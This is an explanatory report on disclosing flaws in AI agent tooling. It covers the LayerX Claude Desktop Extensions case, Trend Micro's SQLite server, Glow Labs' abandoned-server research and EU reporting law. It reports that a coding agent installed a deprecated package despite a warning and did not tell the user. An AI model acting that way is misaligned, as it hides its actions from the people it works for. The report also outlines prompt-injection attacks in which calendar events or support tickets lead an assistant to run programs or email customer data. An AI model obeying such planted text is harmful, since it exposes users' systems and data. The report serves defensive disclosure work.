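On February 9, 2026, the browser security company LayerX published a flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions that Anthropic had declined to fix. These extensions are MCP servers that users can install in Anthropic's desktop application with one click. They run outside a sandbox, so an extension can read files or run programs with the user's permissions.

LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a user who has connected Google Calendar to Claude and installed Desktop Commander, an extension that can run commands. A calendar event contains instructions to download and run a program. When the user asks Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it", Claude carries out the instructions. LayerX says the flaw affects 50 extensions and more than 10,000 active users.

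Anthropic told LayerX that the flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions "falls outside our current threat model", because users choose which local servers to run and what to permit. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, a spokesperson said the attack works only if the victim has intentionally installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts. The magazine added Anthropic's comments on February 10, the day after LayerX published its findings.

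LayerX's claim that the attack needs no confirmation and Anthropic's explanation that the user had turned confirmation off can both be true. LayerX's post doesn't mention that setting, although it is probably the easiest condition for a user to change, and recommends that nobody use MCP connectors on systems "where security matters". Many companies would ignore that advice because they would lose every connector. They would have found it easier to follow a narrower warning to leave approval prompts on and keep command-running extensions away from calendars that accept outsiders' invitations.

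Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, also scored the flaw himself, giving it the maximum severity of 10.0 under versions 3.0 and 4.0 of the standard scoring system. In version 3.0, a flaw can score 10.0 only if the attack needs no action from a user, but LayerX's demonstration began with a user's request. The flaw is still serious because that request was ordinary.

LayerX published the full text of the malicious event, including a real download address. Deployers didn't need either to protect themselves. But the event contained no special wording or hidden text, so an attacker could easily have written something similar from a summary.

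Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a developer who installs a command-running tool and understands what it does, but weaker for someone who installs an extension with one click from Anthropic's own marketplace and wouldn't expect a calendar invitation to start a program. Anthropic controls the application that passes text from one extension to another, and could require fresh approval when a calendar entry leads to a command. Desktop Commander's developers might also have been able to add a check, but LayerX mentions contacting only Anthropic in its post. Paz told Infosecurity Magazine that the industry needs a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who secures each layer.

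### Trend Micro and the archived SQLite server

In 2025 the security company Trend Micro found a flaw in Anthropic's reference MCP server for SQLite, a small database program. Anthropic had already abandoned the server. It inserted a user's text directly into database commands, so an attacker could add commands of their own. This mistake, called SQL injection, has been known for decades and has a standard fix.

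Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* explains why the mistake is more serious in a server that an AI agent uses. In its example, an attacker submits a support ticket that secretly creates a second one. An AI agent later reads that ticket, treats its text as an instruction and emails customer data to the attacker.

Anthropic archived the repository on May 29, 2025, and Trend Micro reported the flaw on June 11. Anthropic replied that the code was an archived demonstration and therefore "out of scope". Trend Micro agreed that Anthropic had clearly labelled it as unfit for production. But developers had already copied the repository more than 5,000 times, and Trend Micro thought many of those copies were probably in live products. The number of copies is a rough guide to exposure, because people often copy a repository and never run it.

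Anthropic could not have repaired those copies, but fixing the original would have given their owners a correction to copy. Trend Micro could not have contacted thousands of owners, so publication was the only practical way to reach most of them. The advisory explained how to check whether they had copied the server, which function to look for and how to correct it, so it largely took the place of the missing patch for people with their own copy. The detail in those instructions is easier to justify than the finished malicious ticket that Trend Micro also printed.

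A downstream party can sometimes release a fix when the original maintainer does not. Datadog Security Labs' *Mcp Vulnerability Case Study* (2025) describes a similar flaw in another reference server, Anthropic's archived one for the database program PostgreSQL. Zed Industries, which maintained its own copy, released a corrected version. The reference code had also been fixed, but nobody had released the fix, and people were still downloading the old package 21,000 times a week in August 2025.

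More than a year later, the problem had spread to software that chooses packages by itself. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports Glow Labs' research into sessions where AI coding agents installed or suggested abandoned MCP servers. In 98% of those sessions, the agent had apparently taken the package's name from the model's training data. The researchers looked only at sessions with an abandoned server, so the 98% figure doesn't measure how often agents choose one. But the packages Glow Labs counted had been downloaded 17.3 million times since July 2025.

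Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in the reference servers, and the maintainers again closed the report as out of scope. The maintainers said they would consider marking a package as deprecated, so that anyone installing it sees a warning. In one session, an agent received such a warning, installed the package anyway and didn't tell the user.

Glow Labs considered who else could act, but each option had a drawback. The makers of coding agents could refuse to install abandoned servers, but all of them would have to do it. Model providers could update the information in their models, but Glow Labs researcher Nadav Claude Cohen thought this too expensive to be likely. Cohen said only a repair by the package's owners would protect people who keep using it. An owner that has stopped maintaining a popular package could reasonably release one last corrected version, or at least put the warning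 where people and agents will see it.

### Alt Security and the flaws still awaiting fixes

On November 25, 2026, Newsweek reported that the security company Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built around MCP. The company had publicly identified five, all of which had fixes, and had privately reported dozens more, many of which were still unfixed (Matthews, 2026, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*).

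One of the five flaws let the researchers get past authentication checks in AWS's MCP server and perform unauthorised actions in a test account. AWS confirmed it in a bulletin on October 27, told users to upgrade and thanked Yuval Elbar for reporting it. Three others were in a tool that connects AI assistants to code repositories, and the fifth was in Ruflo, an open-source AI platform.

Alt Security's approach fits a horizontal case well. The flaws were in different products, so users of the five fixed products could learn about the fixes without waiting for dozens of other developers. Unlike in the previous two cases, those developers had not necessarily refused to fix anything. A developer who hasn't finished a fix is still entitled to the agreed embargo, and Alt Security did not name the unfixed products in Newsweek.

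The public count of unfixed flaws helps deployers very little, because a company that reads that dozens of MCP products have flaws can't tell whether to disconnect its own. Attackers, however, learn that a search would probably find flaws, and perhaps how quickly. Alt Security used an AI tool to speed up its search, and Elbar told Newsweek that the search "took three days". The owners of the remaining products therefore have less time than a normal embargo suggests, and Alt Security should give each of them a firm date.

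Newsweek also blamed the wrong party in its headline, which placed the flaws in "Anthropic tech". Noa Hen, Alt Security's co-founder, said they came mainly from how developers had implemented MCP, not from the protocol. Hen did not think any single company was at fault and praised Anthropic for handing MCP to an independent foundation.

### The arguments for and against publishing

Deployers can disconnect a dangerous tool only if they know about the flaw. Waiting to publish benefits users while vendors prepare a fix, because the secrecy is temporary. If every vendor has refused to fix the flaw, it stays open indefinitely, and an attacker may find it before any vendor changes its mind. Publication is also easier to justify when a vendor says the behaviour is intended and safe, because the vendor then has weak grounds for objecting to a description of it. Anthropic did not object when OX Security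 announced its plan to publish.

The main objection to publishing is that attackers can use the information, while many users can't act on it. A small company may depend on the connector or have nobody who understands the advisory. Other users don't know they have the software. According to Zorz, security tools and software inventories often miss servers that coding agents install, and the flaws Glow Labs found have no CVE identifiers.

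A rough calculation shows when the objection succeeds. Let *a* be the share of exposed users who protect themselves after publication, and let *m* be the factor by which publication raises the risk for everyone else. If all users were equally exposed beforehand, publication lowers the total risk when

(1 − *a*)*m* < 1

If half the users act, publication does more good than harm as long as it less than doubles the risk for the others. If a quarter act, it can raise the others' risk by no more than a third. In the 2016 test of mass notification described earlier, roughly a quarter of the vulnerable websites were no longer exploitable after a month, although their owners had received private messages. If 90% act, publication still does more good than harm even if the risk to the rest rises almost tenfold.

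Nobody can measure *m* in advance, but the formula can help a reporter decide which details to publish. Clear instructions for disconnecting or restricting a tool increase *a*, while a working attack mainly increases *m*. For the insurer's leak, a configuration warning probably does more good than harm even if few companies follow it, because it barely raises *m*. For a coding error that an attacker could exploit from anywhere, the reporter should be more careful, and might first spend a few weeks looking for someone like Zed who can release a corrected copy.

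The calculation also assumes that the flaw will stay secret if no one publishes it. AI tools find flaws quickly, so attackers may learn of this one anyway, and users would then have no instructions. Publication can also put pressure on vendors, but the evidence for this is mixed. GitHub added several controls in the months after Invariant Labs published its finding, but did not say that the post had prompted them. Anthropic explained its position after LayerX published but did not announce a change.

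Another objection is that an advisory about a refusal to fix a flaw tends to make one company look responsible for a fault that several share. Large vendors are the most likely targets because their names attract readers. The advisory should therefore be written carefully, and a reporter who can't describe each party's part accurately isn't ready to publish. It should still include the names, since deployers can't act on an advisory that doesn't say which products are involved.

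### What a fair advisory says about each party

As with the GitHub finding, a fair title names the dangerous combination, for example "AI assistants that read outsiders' files and send email can leak customer data". The advisory then sets out what each party controls, when it received the report, what the reporter asked for and how it replied. With invented replies, the summary could look like this:

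| Party | Its part in the leak | Told | Position on March 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the email connector | The tool can send to any address | December 7 | New version lets customers restrict addresses |
| Platform | Does not require approval for outgoing email | December 7 | Declined; says the storage service should limit access |
| Model provider | The model sometimes obeys text in files | December 7 | Training continues; the attack still worked in 6 of 20 runs |
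| File-storage service | Connectors can read whole folders | January 13 | Still assessing the report |
| Deployers | Choose which tools and files to combine | General advice in January | Should update the connector and restrict its addresses |

The advisory shouldn't name the insurer without its consent. Naming it wouldn't help other deployers and could attract attackers before the insurer has finished checking its logs.

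The reporter should describe each reply accurately. If a platform answered and gave a reason for not changing the approval setting, the reporter can write that it "declined to change the approval setting", but not that it "ignored the report". The reporter should also distinguish a vendor that "has not replied" from one that "does not consider this a vulnerability". If a vendor sends a statement, the reporter should print it in full or link to it, and explain any disagreement separately.

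Readers also need to know what conditions limit the flaw. LayerX's advisory would have been fairer to Anthropic and more useful to users if LayerX had stated that the flaw works only when the user has allowed the tools to run without prompts. A reporter who assigns a severity score should also say so and explain the assumptions behind it, because readers may otherwise think the vendor or an independent body assigned it.

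Reporters should also disclose their own interests. Many of these findings come from companies that sell protection against the class of flaw they describe, and these companies benefit when the flaw looks severe and the vendor looks careless. Their findings may still be correct, but readers can judge the advice better if they know the author sells a remedy.

Finally, the advisory should date each party's position and give an address for corrections. If the platform adds an approval prompt in April, the reporter should update the page promptly, because companies may still be using the old entry to decide whether to keep the tool disconnected.

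## What law and contract say about publishing and reporting

A researcher can be sued even for publishing a fair and accurate advisory. The risk depends partly on whether everyone whose systems or files the tests reached had permitted them, and partly on whether the researcher has promised anyone to keep the flaw confidential. Either problem can arise without the other, so a researcher who had permission for every test may still have agreed not to publish. Whether any vendor has a legal duty to report the flaw or pass it on is a separate question.

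### Permission from one party

A safe harbour is an organisation's promise not to take legal action over research that follows its rules. CISA and its partners recommend one in every disclosure policy, and their July 2026 guide includes a sample clause. Under it, the supplier treats research that follows its policy as authorised, helps to resolve the problem, and does not pursue or recommend legal action. If a third party sues the researcher, the supplier promises only that "we will make this authorization known."

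That promise could help show good faith. But the supplier doesn't offer to pay for a lawyer or to persuade the other company to drop its case, and it can't grant permission for computers that belong to someone else. TechInformed also notes that the legal boundary is narrower than the phrase "safe harbor" can imply.

Suppose a researcher tests the AI platform that the insurer uses, under a policy with this clause. They open their own account, upload a repair estimate containing planted instructions and switch on the same email connector as the insurer. The assistant follows the instructions and calls the connector, which runs on the connector author's server. A bug in that server makes it return a claim belonging to one of the insurer's customers. The test has now reached the platform, the connector's author and the insurer, but only the platform had agreed to it.

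| What the test reached | Who could permit it | What the platform's clause does |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's own account and files | Platform | Authorises the test |
| The way the platform calls connectors | Platform | Authorises the test if the policy includes this feature |
| The connector's server | Author of the connector | Lets the researcher show that the platform had agreed to its own part |
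| The customer's claim | Insurer, within the limits of data protection law | Gives no permission to read it |

The researcher could easily lose the platform's protection too. The guide advises suppliers to limit researchers to the minimum needed to confirm a flaw, and says a policy may prohibit copying data. Saving the claim as proof, or repeating the request to see how many more claims it returns, could break both rules. The researcher should stop at once, note the time and the type of data but not its contents, and tell the insurer and the connector's author the same day.

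The researcher can avoid most of this risk by filling the account with invented claims, as Invariant Labs did with its own GitHub repositories, and running a private copy of the connector if its licence allows. Otherwise, they should ask the connector's author for written permission before testing.

### The US policy on good-faith research

The main US anti-hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or, in some circumstances, to go beyond the access one has. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of its manual for federal prosecutors last updated in May 2022, tells them to decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant carried out, and intended, good-faith security research. Three conditions define such research:

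- The person accessed the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw.
- They worked in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public.
- They used what they learned primarily to make that class of product, or its users, safer.

The policy also says that breaking a public website's terms of service is not enough for a charge of exceeding authorised access. The computer's code or configuration has to set the boundary. Prosecutors may still charge someone who has permission to use one account but opens another person's. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* gives other users' emails as an example, which is close to the customer's claim. Prosecutors would have to prove that the researcher knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. That would be difficult if a record appeared unexpectedly, but easier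 if the researcher deliberately asked for a second.

Once someone entitled to grant access has expressly withdrawn it, the Department treats any further access as unauthorised. If the connector's author sends a clear written demand to stop, the researcher should stop testing that server, even if the platform still welcomes tests.

The policy is also only guidance for federal prosecutors, and it creates no right that a defendant can enforce. Krebs on Security's *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* (2022) reported legal experts' warning that the policy does not provide a defence in court or protect against civil suits. The insurer could therefore still sue, and a state or foreign prosecutor could still bring a case.

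It also predates ChatGPT and doesn't discuss a test in which an AI agent opens the file. A researcher might argue that they only wrote text in a folder they were allowed to edit, but a prosecutor might answer that the planted text was how they gained access. Until a court settles the point, it is safer for testers to assume they are responsible for whatever they make an agent open.

Good faith also depends on what the reporter does after the test. The Department gives extortion as its example of bad faith, so a reporter should never make the publication date depend on payment. Any request for a reward should go in the bounty programme's form and be kept out of letters about the publication date.

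The joint guide does not change other laws that limit what researchers can do. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, and its exemption for security research is up for renewal, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io. The British government said in July that a legal defence for researchers belonged in a National Security Bill, which it had not yet published.

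### When one bounty programme requires consent to publish

A company may make silence a condition of its permission or reward. In non-binding guidance, CISA and its partners advise suppliers to avoid blanket restrictions such as non-disclosure agreements, and to check that any bounty service they hire doesn't impose one.

Suppose the platform's bounty terms forbid publication without its consent, the connector's author asks only for 90 days, and the insurer has no policy. A reporter who accepts the platform's terms has to keep that promise. The connector's author, the insurer and anyone else who finds the flaw have promised the platform nothing under those terms, so they remain free to discuss it. What the reporter can still publish depends on the wording. These are four possible versions:

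| What the terms restrict | What the reporter can probably still publish |
|---|---|
| Information that the platform supplies | Their own findings, but not the platform's replies |
| Everything in the submitted report | Only what the report left out |
| Any flaw in the platform's products | The connector's part, if they can describe it without revealing the platform's |
| Publication by anyone who wants a reward | Everything, if they give up the money |

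Under the second version, a reporter who sends this platform the whole chain of conditions for a combination flaw may lose the freedom to publish any of it, including the connector's part.

Reporting the flaw to the connector's author before accepting the platform's terms helps only to some extent. The earlier report doesn't breach the terms, and the author can warn customers or publish an advisory. But the reporter may still need consent to publish their own advisory, unless the terms exempt information the reporter already had or that has become public. If the reporter accepts the terms first, writing to the author afterwards could breach them.

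The reporter also needs to check when the promise begins. If the terms take effect on registration or when testing starts, the reporter made the promise before finding the flaw, so contacting the connector's author before contacting the platform makes no difference.

A reporter who publishes in breach of the terms could lose the reward or be sued. The breach is less likely to make the earlier test a federal crime. The U.S. Department of Justice says it will not argue, in cases about exceeding authorised access, that breaking a contract automatically ended a person's authorisation.

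It is safer to settle the matter before accepting any terms. The reporter can write:

> I have found a flaw that also involves another organisation's software. Before I submit it, please confirm in writing that I may report it to every affected organisation today, and that I may publish on 8 March 2027 without further consent. I will send you the draft two weeks before I publish.

If the platform refuses, the reporter can use an ordinary security address or a coordinator such as CERT/CC, after checking that neither route has the same condition. They would probably lose the reward, but a few thousand dollars isn't worth promising never to warn the connector's other customers.

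### Reporting duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets the most detailed duties for vendors. It applies to "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software supplied on the EU market that can connect to a device or network. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever markets the product under their own name. Some duties began on September 11, 2026, and the rest start on December 11, 2027.

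Since September, a manufacturer has had to report any flaw in its product that attackers are actively exploiting. It does so in stages:

1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware, it sends an early warning.
2. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it describes the product, the flaw, the attack and any measures that users can take.
3. Within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available, it sends a final report.

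The reports go to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT). The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Severe security incidents must be reported in the same 24-hour and 72-hour stages, with a final report due a month after the 72-hour one. These duties also cover products sold before 2027. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

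A researcher's test doesn't trigger these deadlines, however serious the flaw. The European Union counts a flaw as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission, and says that flaws found in good faith should not require a report. A failed attack does not seem to meet this definition, which is more precise than the wording people argued over in the PHP case.

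A reporter can still trigger a manufacturer's reporting deadline by passing on evidence of a real attack. Under the Commission's July 2026 guidance, a manufacturer becomes aware once an initial assessment gives it reasonable certainty, and Addleshaw Goddard notes that the information may come from a customer's complaint or the press. If the insurer finds stolen claims on Monday and tells everyone, the connector's author might become aware that evening and the platform on Thursday, and each would have its own deadline. ENISA's reporting site does not record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited flaw, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's independent guide *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Companies have to keep that evidence themselves, and a reporter should keep a copy of any warning it sends.

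These reports don't automatically end an embargo. A CSIRT can delay sharing one with its counterparts in other countries while coordinated disclosure is under way. If it learned of the attacks through that process, it can wait until the parties consent, but no longer than strictly necessary. More people will still know about the flaw, so the parties should include these authorities when they estimate the risk of a leak.

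Anyone may voluntarily report a flaw to a CSIRT or ENISA, and reporting does not itself increase their liability. If an outsider reports active exploitation, the CSIRT has to inform the manufacturer without undue delay. This gives reporters another way to reach a connector author who ignores email.

### Duties that start in December 2027

The most useful new rule for shared flaws is Article 13(6). A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its product will have to report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. It will also have to deal with the flaw in its own product and share any correction it has written. The rule goes further than CERT/CC and FIRST, which only encourage companies to forward reports, but it doesn't require the manufacturer to tell other companies that use the same component.

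In the dispute over how MCP launches commands, an application developer who decides that the official software development kit has a flaw will have to tell the kit's maintainers and protect the application's own users, even if the maintainers decline to act. This duty partly supports Anthropic's view that application developers must check their input. It also means that maintainers may receive the same complaint from many companies, each legally required to send it.

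Manufacturers will also need a coordinated disclosure policy, a contact address, a list of their product's main components and a secure default configuration. They must fix flaws without delay and, once an update is available, publish what it fixed. If they can justify the delay, they may wait to publish until users have had a chance to install the update. CISA and its partners overstate the regulation's reach when they say in their guide that it requires a disclosure policy from "all suppliers" operating in the EU.

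Many connector authors will have no such duties. An individual who gives software away is outside the regulation, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). An organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use can be a "steward", with lighter duties. It must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, if it helps to develop the software, report active exploitation. The Agentic AI Foundation could well be a steward of MCP. If a company builds an unpaid author's connector into a commercial product, the company must deal with the connector's flaws.

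### How far the regulation covers hosted AI

Most people use AI models on someone else's servers, and Orrick explains that software running remotely is usually outside the regulation. But a manufacturer's remote processing counts as part of its product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The European Union gives the example of a mobile app that needs a database or programming interface that its manufacturer developed.

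Whether the rules cover a model may therefore depend on how a customer reaches it. The table applies the definitions to versions of the insurer's assistant. No court has ruled on these cases, and the Commission's guidance isn't binding.

| Part of the system | Probable position |
|---|---|
| Chat service that staff open in a browser | Outside |
| Installed chat app that depends on its maker's own hosted model | Inside, including the model service |
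| Hosted model that another company's installed app calls | The app is inside, but the model service is probably outside |
| Email connector that a firm sells for installation | Inside |
| The same connector running only on its author's server | Outside, unless it supports a product from the same author |
| Assistant that the insurer sets up only for its own staff | The insurer is probably not a manufacturer, since it supplies the assistant to nobody |

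In the second row, a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI would have duties as the manufacturer of a desktop app, even though most of the work happens on its servers. In the third row, the app's maker did not develop the model and is not responsible for its design. The maker must still secure the app, but the regulation gives it no power to make the model provider retrain the model.

Article 13(6) applies to components that are part of a manufacturer's product, so it may not cover connectors that customers add. A platform could argue that it has no duty to contact the email connector's author because the insurer added the connector. This argument is weaker if the platform supplied the connector ready-installed.

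NIS2, a separate EU law on network security, applies to medium-sized and large cloud services. It requires organisations it classes as essential or important to report significant incidents, but Addleshaw Goddard notes that countries differ on when the duty starts and who receives the report.

### The AI Act's incident duties

The reporting rules in the EU's AI Act cover serious incidents, meaning those that lead to harm such as a death, serious damage to property, major disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. They would not cover a flaw that a researcher finds before it causes such harm.

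Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Deployers that identify one must inform the provider first, which resembles the upstream duty in the Cyber Resilience Act. A July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The high-risk rules probably won't cover the insurer's assistant, because the AI Act treats pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance as high-risk, but not an assistant that reads car repair estimates.

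Since August 2, 2025, the AI Act has separately required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk, to track and report serious incidents. A large theft of personal data through a prompt injection might qualify as a breach of fundamental rights law, but the provider could dispute whether its model caused the theft. Orrick reports that the Commission may later issue guidance on how the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act fit together.

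### Whether anyone has a right to publish or a duty to fix

None of these rules gives a reporter a right to publish. Someone who obtained the information lawfully and promised nothing can usually publish because no rule forbids it, but the lack of such a rule does not cancel a contract. CERT/CC's view that a vendor's refusal ends the reporter's obligation is a professional norm and does not release anyone from bounty terms they have accepted.

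The Cyber Resilience Act's introduction says manufacturers' disclosure policies should let them repair a flaw before details reach "third parties" or the public. The passage places no duty on people who report flaws, but vendors may still cite it. A platform, for example, could use it to object to telling the connector's author on the same day. That objection makes little sense if the platform can't repair the flaw without the author. The introduction also encourages EU countries to protect researchers from prosecution and civil liability, but doesn't require it.

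The regulation gives public authorities some power to publish. If a manufacturer fails to tell its users about an exploited flaw in time, a CSIRT may do so. In a severe incident, the CSIRT may also inform the public or require the manufacturer to do so.

None of these rules names the party that must fix a combination flaw, either. The European Union's regulation in effect requires both the manufacturer of a faulty component and the company that builds it into a product to fix it, provided the regulation covers both. But the regulation defines a vulnerability as a weakness of a product, so in the insurer's leak, the platform, the connector's author and the storage service could each say that its own product has no vulnerability.

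A reporter's one good answer is that manufacturers must assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable use. The regulation's introduction also mentions threats that pass through several products before reaching their target. A firm that sells an email tool for AI assistants can easily foresee that some of them will read text from strangers. It should therefore at least have to consider the risk, though it could decide that a warning is enough. The regulation lets the authorities, but not reporters, demand to see the firm's assessment.

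### What contracts should add

Since the law leaves these gaps, the companies have to settle in their contracts who tells whom about flaws. The insurer may have a contract with the platform but none with the model provider, and may have accepted the connector's standard terms without reading them. An open-source connector usually comes with a licence that disclaims all liability and includes no commitment to give notice.

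Addleshaw Goddard advises manufacturers to require suppliers to report flaws early enough to meet the Cyber Resilience Act's deadlines, and to expect business customers to ask the same of them. A supplier's silence doesn't make the manufacturer late, because the deadlines run only from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the flaw. Early notice from the supplier still gives the manufacturer time to protect its users and useful information for the 72-hour report.

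The insurer has its own deadlines if a leak affects real customers. EU data protection law gives it 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, and it must also tell the customers if the risk to them is high. A researcher who sees a real claim may cause such a breach without malice, even though the same event would not count as active exploitation under the Cyber Resilience Act. EU rules for financial firms require a first report of a major technical incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

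Notice can take much longer when it passes along a chain of contracts. If the connector's author has 48 hours to tell the platform, and the platform has another 48 to tell the insurer, the insurer may learn of a flaw four days after the author does. The insurer would not have missed its own deadlines, but an attacker could have been reading claims the whole time. Requiring the author to notify the insurer directly within 48 hours would halve the delay.

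The definition of the event matters as much as the number of hours. EU law already requires a company that processes personal data for another to report a breach without undue delay. A contract that merely repeats this rule says nothing about a flaw that nobody has exploited, which is exactly what a researcher reports. The insurer could ask each supplier for a clause such as this:

> The supplier will notify the customer within 24 hours of confirming a flaw that could expose the customer's data, even if no one has exploited it and the supplier believes another company should fix it. The notice will state what the customer can disable or restrict. The customer may share it in confidence with any other supplier whose help it needs.

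The middle of the first sentence covers a supplier that says its product's behaviour is intended. The last sentence lets the insurer warn the connector's author when it needs to, despite any confidentiality clause. A large platform may refuse to change its standard terms for one customer, and an unpaid author has little reason to sign anything. The insurer can still decide which connectors to allow, and could allow those that read outsiders' files or send email only where the supplier accepts the clause.

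When a product is made specially for one business, the Cyber Resilience Act lets the manufacturer and the customer agree to depart from the rules on secure defaults and free security updates. Customers may also want to check what they agreed to, because an insurer that commissions its own connector, for example, could have to pay to fix a flaw that a researcher reports.
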